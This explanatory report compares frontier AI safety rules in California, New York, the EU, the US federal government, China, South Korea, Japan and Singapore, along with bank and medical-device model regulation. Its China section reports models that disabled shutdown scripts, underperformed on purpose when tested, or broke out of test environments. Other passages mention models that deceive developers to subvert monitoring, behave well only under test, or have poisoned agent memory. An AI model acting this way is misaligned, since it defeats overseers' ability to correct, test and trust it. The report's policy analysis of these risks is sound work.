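Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. The law does not specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". According to a later Assembly analysis, lawmakers then narrowed the bill further by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

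SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. A company that promises four weeks of outside testing for every new model breaks the law if it stops one test after three weeks, while a company that promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never runs any probably does not. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main pressure to promise more is publicity, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read and compare the frameworks.

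When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 prohibits a developer from releasing a model that did badly in these assessments only if the developer's own framework rules out the release.

The law also requires the framework to describe how the company manages risk from models that only its staff use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state should therefore learn what the company concluded even about a model it never releases, whereas the EU's AI Office might not. The public will not see these summaries, because they are exempt from the state's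 public records law.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

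Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This requirement could cover the model from the earlier test cases that follows the rules only when it detects a test. The developer would first have to catch the deception in real use and judge that it had made a catastrophe more likely.

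SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

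SB 53's whistleblower protections matter because the law provides for no inspections or audits. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The state also receives incident reports and quarterly summaries, but the companies write those themselves.

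Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay at most 0.002% of that per violation, compared with $1.5 billion under the EU's maximum of 3%. Fines for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation, but the fine alone is too small to change a decision about an important model.

### SB 53 and the EU Code side by side

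METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for a hypothetical developer that must satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. METR based the August version mainly on the Code. In November it added California's requirements and a key showing whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. Most of the structure still comes from the Code. The November version also has a new section on risk reports for internal use, a subject on which SB 53, unlike the Code, requires regular reports.

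| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Four named risks, plus other large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society |
| Thresholds | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Set measurable tiers, at least one of them beyond what the company's own models can do, and add a safety margin |
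| Outside evaluators | Describe how the company uses them | Normally required |
| Internal use | Summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months | Lighter evaluations; the full report comes with release |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with some redactions | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary if that helps to reduce risk |

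Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules give developers a specific threshold, so METR had to invent some. In one of its examples, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer that wrote 80 hours instead could still satisfy the wording of SB 53, but the EU's AI Office could ask why that was appropriate. METR wrote the November version to meet or exceed both sets of requirements, but it does not believe that its own example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

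### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a rule prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and a requirement for an independent audit every year. The original's maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones no longer apply.

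New York's amended act copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, its thresholds for models and companies, and its framework, so one published framework can probably serve for both states. New York differs mainly in enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also register with the state, renew at least every two years, and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services mostly lacks. But lawmakers removed the act's whistleblower section, so an employee who reports a danger has less specific protection in New York than in California.

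New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to the Chip Dispatch article.

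### Federal testing and the withdrawal of two models

The federal government was testing models before it had a formal policy on their release. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its predecessor dating back to 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

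President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second arrangement, which deals with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not affect the designation. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the arrangement also excludes open models, which anyone can download.

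Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the controls were apparently triggered by an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It criticised the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

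OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it does. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare, he points out that the administration had not published its framework for the voluntary arrangement, so outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to the framework or whether companies may share models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued in September to enforce its request for information about it.

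Conner had made the fuller case in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model first and has approved the date of a public release. After Anthropic lost access to its own market, other companies had good reason to treat a government request as an order. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to letting an administration that was already in a legal fight with Anthropic use secret criteria. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

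Some people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto system of involuntary preapproval in June, just after OpenAI limited its release.

The first objection to this description is legal. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing by this order, because the order invoked no statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A company that ignored the voluntary arrangement would not violate the order. However, export controls do rest on existing law, and the Commerce Department showed that it could use them to take a model off the market within days. For a company, the threat of losing a product after launch can have much the same effect as a requirement to ask permission first.

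Two cases in one summer are not enough to show a settled system. In both, the government had real power over releases, but that power lacked features a licence normally has, such as published conditions and a way to appeal. SB 53 does not require very much, but a developer can read it and work out what it must do, which is not possible with a classified threshold and an unpublished framework.

### Whether federal law will override the states

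Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. No federal statute pre-empted SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration had tried to limit state AI laws by other means. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

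Pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law based on notifying the people affected, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending.

Congress could settle the question by statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly cover risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place.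 Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of that version.

It may be hard to tell which law is stricter. Suppose a federal act gave developers seven days to report an incident and set a maximum fine of $10 million. New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter, but its $1 million fine for a first violation would be more lenient. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

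### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go much further than either state. In the November essay that announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, he outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

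The largest change under Amodei's plan would be the power to block training. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a state can fine a company that breaks its own promises, but cannot stop it from training or releasing a model on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The plan would also give a public authority the final decision, which Anthropic's policy leaves to the company's managers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a start-up can, so such rules could protect it from competition. The strength of the objection depends largely on which companies the rules would cover. A revenue threshold like California's would spare most start-ups, and the waiting period would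 most burden companies whose models can already speed up research, including Anthropic. But a threshold would not stop the largest companies from influencing how the government defines a risky training run, especially if officials have to rely on them for technical expertise.

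## Frameworks in China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

A company normally has to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. This is close to the licensing system that Conner accuses the US government of creating in practice, but China runs it openly and publishes the tests a chatbot should pass. South Korea has a broad AI law with very small fines, while Japan and Singapore rely mostly on voluntary guidance.

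### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to pick one. China's main standard for testing generative AI is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its official English title uses "Basic security requirements", but the American think tank CSET translated the same words as "Basic Safety Requirements" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

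A document about *anquan* can cover a wide range of problems. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, includes false output, biased algorithms, stolen models and models that deceive their testers. It also includes countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, so a US ban on chip exports to China counts as an AI safety risk. This risk appears in the same chapter as models that refuse to obey their users.

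The biased loan model, the poisoner's helper and the model that behaves well only during tests all fit this meaning of *anquan*. Without more context, an official who promises to protect AI *anquan* could mean censorship, defence against hackers or keeping people in control of AI.

### Framework 2.0 and its successor

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the framework with NIST's because neither is binding.

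Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and pairs specific ones with technical countermeasures, some much more concrete than others. It recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data so that terrorists can't use a model to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A developer can do that, and an inspector could check that it was done. The framework also warns that flaws in an open model may spread to every product built on it. In response, it says that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

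To address loss of control, TC260 recommended circuit breakers and a "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said people should keep the final decision at critical stages. Version 3.0, which replaced this text on 14 September 2026, describes why a switch may not be enough. It cites industry reports that some models responded to a shutdown instruction by changing or disabling the shutdown script and continuing their task. Other models reportedly performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

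The main addition in 2026 is guidance on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. TC260 lists weaknesses in four areas: an agent's identity and permissions, planning, tools and memory. If the hospital's triage assistant stored past cases in its memory, for example, an attacker might plant false ones so that it ranked certain patients too low. Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents and also covers robots.

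Both versions grade risk by how capable the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A triage assistant used in 1,000 hospitals could therefore get a higher grade than the same assistant used in one. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 asked each industry's regulators to adapt the grades to their own field. This leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to those regulators.

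Version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility for safety, from design to withdrawal. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, an official researcher describes three layers of checks, in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators review some cases and make spot checks. A CAC official says in the same report that China urgently needs better routine tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

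None of this is mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products. The first version offers some precedent for this. Four months after releasing it in 2024, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

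### What the national standard tests

The binding rules for chatbots are in China's Interim Measures of 2023, which regulate generative AI services for the public. Providers must assess the safety of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and must register those services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the test standard as a supporting document that makes the Interim Measures more specific.

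The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a provider that ignored it would probably have trouble registering. The standard probably would not cover the invented hospital's assistant, because only nurses use the assistant and the standard defines a generative AI service as one for the public. It would cover a symptom checker that anyone could open on a phone.

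The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number on each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
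| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to someone's health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions.

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the country's image, and undermining national unity. The broader categories of false and harmful information, and of other illegal content, could also cover political speech. The rest of the group includes material that many governments restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

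The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of control, and none specifically concerns help with weapons or cyberattacks. A tester could count advice on poisoning someone as a danger to health, and bomb instructions as illegal content. A biased answer about borrowers would count as discrimination. But a model that behaved well only during tests would pass, because testers assess the content of each answer and the standard includes no test for deception.

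### The pass marks

Providers test the model's answers in three ways:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer avoid all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

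Only the 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, although the main text requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

The third test prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refused every question about the government would do very well on the second test but fail the third. A model could still pass both by repeating the official view, so the third test does more to limit refusals than to limit censorship.

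The 90% pass mark applies to the model's original output, before any filter removes part of it. It allows up to one in ten answers to be illegal or harmful, but users should see fewer because the provider must also screen what they type and monitor the service. China therefore assesses both the model and the product built on it.

A bigger weakness is that 90% is an average across all the risks. Suppose the provider of a symptom checker writes the minimum of 20 questions on grossly inaccurate answers, out of 2,000 in total. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them:

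1,000 × (20 ÷ 2,000) = 10

The model could give dangerously wrong medical advice on all 10 questions and still pass if it made no more than 90 mistakes on the other 990. The standard separately requires medical services to have protection suited to their risks, but it sets no pass mark for it.

Providers also write the questions, so they have a reason to write easy ones. The standard partly guards against this by defining a safety question bank as a set of questions that can make the model produce risky output. Under the reference methods, providers should update their question banks at least once a month, so a model trained to recognise last month's questions should not keep its advantage for long.

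The rules on training data are stricter in one respect, because a provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of a random sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". If 6% of the posts sampled from a medical forum are abusive, the provider must reject the whole forum, even if the rest would have improved its model's advice.

The Chinese state sets the acceptable error rate for public chatbots, whereas NIST and Article 9 of the EU AI Act leave such numbers to the organisation. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* questions how closely companies will follow the Chinese standards while they are rushing to develop new models.

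### Whether China gives priority to loss of control

China's leaders talk about loss of control over AI more than the country's chatbot tests would suggest. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that Framework 2.0 made preventing it a principle of governance. In a 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is unlikely to be representative.

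Other evidence suggests a lower priority. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low concern because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. Version 3.0 calls innovation the first priority.

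In July 2026, China's standards authority approved work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre on industrial security, reported the decision, along with the government's main planning agency's plan to speed up work on a general AI law. An earlier issue reported that interim rules on AI services that imitate human interaction had taken effect in mid-July.

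The agent standard will be better evidence of China's priorities than speeches. If it requires developers to show that an agent obeys a shutdown command and stays inside its test environment, China will have a binding test for part of the loss-of-control problem. It could instead focus on passwords, permissions and personal data, which are easier to inspect.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the law covers high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI and transparency about generative AI. Officials described the safety duties for frontier models as a world first. That is true only among countries, because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks.

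The rules for high-impact AI apply to its use in fields where it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) gives healthcare and nuclear safety as examples. The invented hospital's assistant would probably count as high-impact. So would the bank's biased loan model, because the Act also lists loan screening.

A company responsible for a high-impact system needs a risk management plan, a plan to protect users, human oversight and records of what it has done. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), it must also give a "meaningful explanation" of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and a summary of the training data. A rejected borrower could find this more useful than a general notice that the bank uses AI. The company must also make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental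 rights before it builds the AI into a product. This wording is weaker than Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires some deployers to complete such an assessment.

The rules for high-performance AI depend mainly on the model and apply from 10^26 operations of training compute, the same figure as in California. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists two more criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Developers of these models may have to identify, assess and reduce their risks. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. A company that trained a very large model and sold it as a diagnostic tool would have to manage the model's risks and also protect the patients affected by the tool.

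Companies first assess for themselves whether their product is high-impact, using guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, and then write the risk management plan. The duties are procedural and leave companies considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

When the law took effect, Park (2026) reported that the maximum fine was 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation and negligible for a large AI company. The ministry's power to order a company to correct or suspend its service is probably a stronger threat. A company that ignores such an order can be fined, and if it has no office in the country, it may have to appoint a representative there.

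The ministry is generally not imposing these small fines for at least the first year. During this grace period, it is also holding off on fact-finding investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The ministry could investigate immediately if a patient died after the hospital's assistant ranked her too low, but it would probably do nothing until 2027 at the earliest if the software firm had only failed to write a risk management plan.

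The delay gives companies time to learn the rules, which start-ups had complained were vaguely worded. It also means that the ministry will mostly intervene after serious harm has occurred, although risk management plans are meant to prevent it. The rules may change before the grace period ends. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revising the Act and its guidelines.

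### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly about developing and using AI, and it created a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. Businesses that use AI must try to become more efficient and create new industries with it. They must also cooperate with government measures, but Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes these responsibilities as non-binding because the Act has no penalties for ignoring them.

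Under Article 16, the government may still give guidance and advice to a business that fails to meet its responsibilities, and may publish the business's name if necessary, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Other laws, such as those on privacy and product liability, continue to apply.

Public naming would probably worry a bank more than a little-known software firm, because a bank depends on its customers' trust and on good relations with its regulators. A small firm could lose little, or even start again under another name. The government also has to find out about a problem before it can name anyone, which in the hospital's case would mean learning about patients whom the hospital itself had not noticed.

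Most of the practical detail is in voluntary guidelines. In December 2025 the government issued general guidelines under the Act, encouraging organisations to manage AI according to its risks. Two ministries then published version 1.2 of the *AI Guidelines for Business* on 31 March 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as non-binding guidance for developers, providers and business users, with advice for each role. It covers the AI lifecycle, and so both the model and its use. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, says on its blog that this version is the first to explicitly include AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots.

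Each company decides how much risk to accept. A hospital that read the guidelines and then chose a limit of 20 missed patients a year would not face a penalty under the Act. It might have to explain its choice if the government asked, and refusing to cooperate would probably be a clearer breach of its responsibilities than choosing a bad limit.

The case for this approach is that detailed rules quickly go out of date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the government's philosophy "agile governance", which relies on guidelines and voluntary initiatives more than on fixed rules. The 2026 update supports this argument somewhat, because the ministries could add agents to the guidance without asking parliament to change the law. But faster guidance helps only if companies follow it, and the Act's main deterrent for a company that profits from ignoring it is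 bad publicity.

### Singapore's guidance and tests of finished applications

Singapore also relies on voluntary frameworks, but its government has done more to find out how companies can test AI products in real use. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its first general AI governance framework in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026.

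The agent framework has four parts. An organisation should assess the risks and limit what the agent can do, make particular people accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and give users the information and training they need. Suppose the hospital wants its triage assistant to order blood tests. It could let the assistant read records and draft an order, but require a nurse to approve it before the laboratory receives it. Limiting the assistant's access would also help on a busy night, when the nurse might approve every draft without reading it.

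The organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, as in Japan. The framework assesses risk mainly by how a model is used, because the same model can be fairly harmless when it drafts an order and dangerous when it can change a patient's medication. Singapore's research agenda focuses more on the model itself. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets priorities for safety research that include assessing loss-of-control risk and studying AI's effects on its users. Its companion report covers managing the risks of agents.

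IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, ran the *Global AI Assurance Pilot* in 2025. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants tested whole applications, including the instructions, data sources and software around each model.

The organisations first had to work out which risks mattered in their own setting, because a general safety test could miss them. Suitable test data was also rarely available, so people had to create realistic and unusual cases, often with help from AI. The invented hospital also lacks suitable test data, since its test includes only about 20 critical patients.

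The testers also found that checking the final answer was sometimes not enough. If the hospital's assistant ranks a patient too low, the model may have misjudged her symptoms, or the records software may have given it another patient's oxygen reading. Retraining the model would not fix a fault in the records software, so the hospital needs to know which happened, and it can find out only by checking the steps in between.

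Testers often used another language model to grade the answers, because people could not check enough of them by hand. According to the pilot's conclusions, such automated judges are necessary at scale, but people need to design them carefully and compare their grades with human ones. The comparison matters most when failures are rare. If 5% of an assistant's rankings are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the correct ones, then out of 1,000 rankings it flags 45 real errors and about 48 correct rankings. A hospital that relied on the judge would estimate the error rate at about 9%, nearly twice the true figure.

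## Sector rules for bank models and medical devices

US bank regulators issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, long before anyone wrote a general framework for AI. Regulators of banks and medical devices start from how an organisation uses a model, and they already have legal powers over that organisation. The UK relies on such regulators instead of an AI act.

### Model risk in banks

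For fifteen years, the main US text on bank models was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This definition covers much more than trained networks. For example, it includes a six-variable formula that predicts whether a borrower will repay, even if one of the variables is a loan officer's opinion.

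Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A scoring formula built on the records of salaried workers may be accurate for them but give wrong results when a bank applies it to the self-employed. The regulators therefore expected banks to check both the model and how they used it.

Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means that informed and objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. This depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model has little incentive to criticise it, and a junior analyst whom the head of lending can ignore lacks the influence to get it changed.

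Banks put this principle into practice through validation. Validators should generally be staff who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in the result. They check whether the design makes sense, monitor whether the model still works as products and customers change, and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank should review every model at least once a year, including models it bought.

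Suppose the invented bank's scoring model predicted that 2% of the 3,478 applicants it approved would default, which is about 70 people. A year later, 118 have defaulted, or 3.4%. If the bank had decided beforehand to tolerate an error of at most half a percentage point, it would have to adjust or rebuild the model. But the comparison would not reveal the gap in wrongful rejections between the two ethnic groups, because it covers only people who got loans. SR 11-7 names financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as the consequences. Mostly, other laws protect the applicants.

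Banks were also to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. With a complete list, a bank can notice when its lending, fraud and capital models all depend on the same data supplier, so that one error could affect all three.

### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve cited fifteen years of experience and advances in modelling. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, validation and the comparison of predictions with outcomes, but is looser on almost every point of procedure.

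| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how often it changes |
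| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
| Use before validation | Not discussed in the 2011 letter | Possible if the need is urgent, with extra controls |

The largest change is that the agencies now say "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound. An examiner who finds that a large bank never validated its scoring model must therefore show that the omission was unsafe, unsound or unlawful.

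The case for loosening the rules is that reviewing a minor, unchanged model every year takes time away from more important models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, has made a similar argument for supervising low-risk uses of AI less strictly (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). The risk is that a bank misjudges which of its models are minor, a mistake that yearly reviews under the old guidance gave it a regular chance to catch.

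SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The agencies explain in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management practices, although banks have the least experience with these systems. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores loan applicants, but not a chatbot that explains the score to them or an agent that approves the loan. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents. According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

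The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which uses the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". OCC (2026) suggests ranking AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

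The framework gives examiners better questions to ask than they had in April, including whether a person approves each action before it happens or only watches and can intervene. But as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks.

### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

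The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before they are sold. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly retrains a model on new data to improve it might therefore have to submit a new application every few months.

A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed there without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts the plan should have: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency kept the same three parts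 in a new version issued in August 2025.

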